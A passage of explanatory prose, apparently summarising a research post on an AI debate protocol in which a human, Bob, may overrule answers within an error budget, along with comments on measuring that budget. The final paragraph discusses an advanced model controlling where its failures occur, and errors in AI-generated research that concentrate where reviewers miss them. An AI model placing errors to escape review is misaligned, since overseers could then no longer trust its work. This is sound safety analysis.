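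Bob's choices also have to be fixed in advance, and a complete list of them would be far too long to write down. The proposal therefore uses a frozen copy of Bob to decide, for each question, whether he would overrule the answer. Test questions show whether the copy overrules too many answers. However, Bob has to work out his whole strategy before the debate starts, which could be very hard, according to the post.

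One commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. A reply suggested spending much more effort on a sample of questions, for example with teams of experts, and comparing the answers. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The first method gives evidence about human error, but the second shows only how much error the system can allow for, which may be less than people make.

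The rule may also be too strict. Some answers depend on a few very specific questions, a tiny share of all possible ones. Bob could overrule every one of them and stay within his limit, so the system would report uncertainty even where people were right. The commenter's example was whether a particular program ever stops running. The proposal is theoretical so far, and the post reports no experiments.

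Letting Bob choose the errors is cautious, but a model's errors may not be random. UK AISI's agenda points out that standard learning theory treats a model's remaining failures as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated research can become concentrated even if no model plans it. Training selects against the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An error rate estimated by those reviewers would then be too low, and the errors they missed could not be treated as random.
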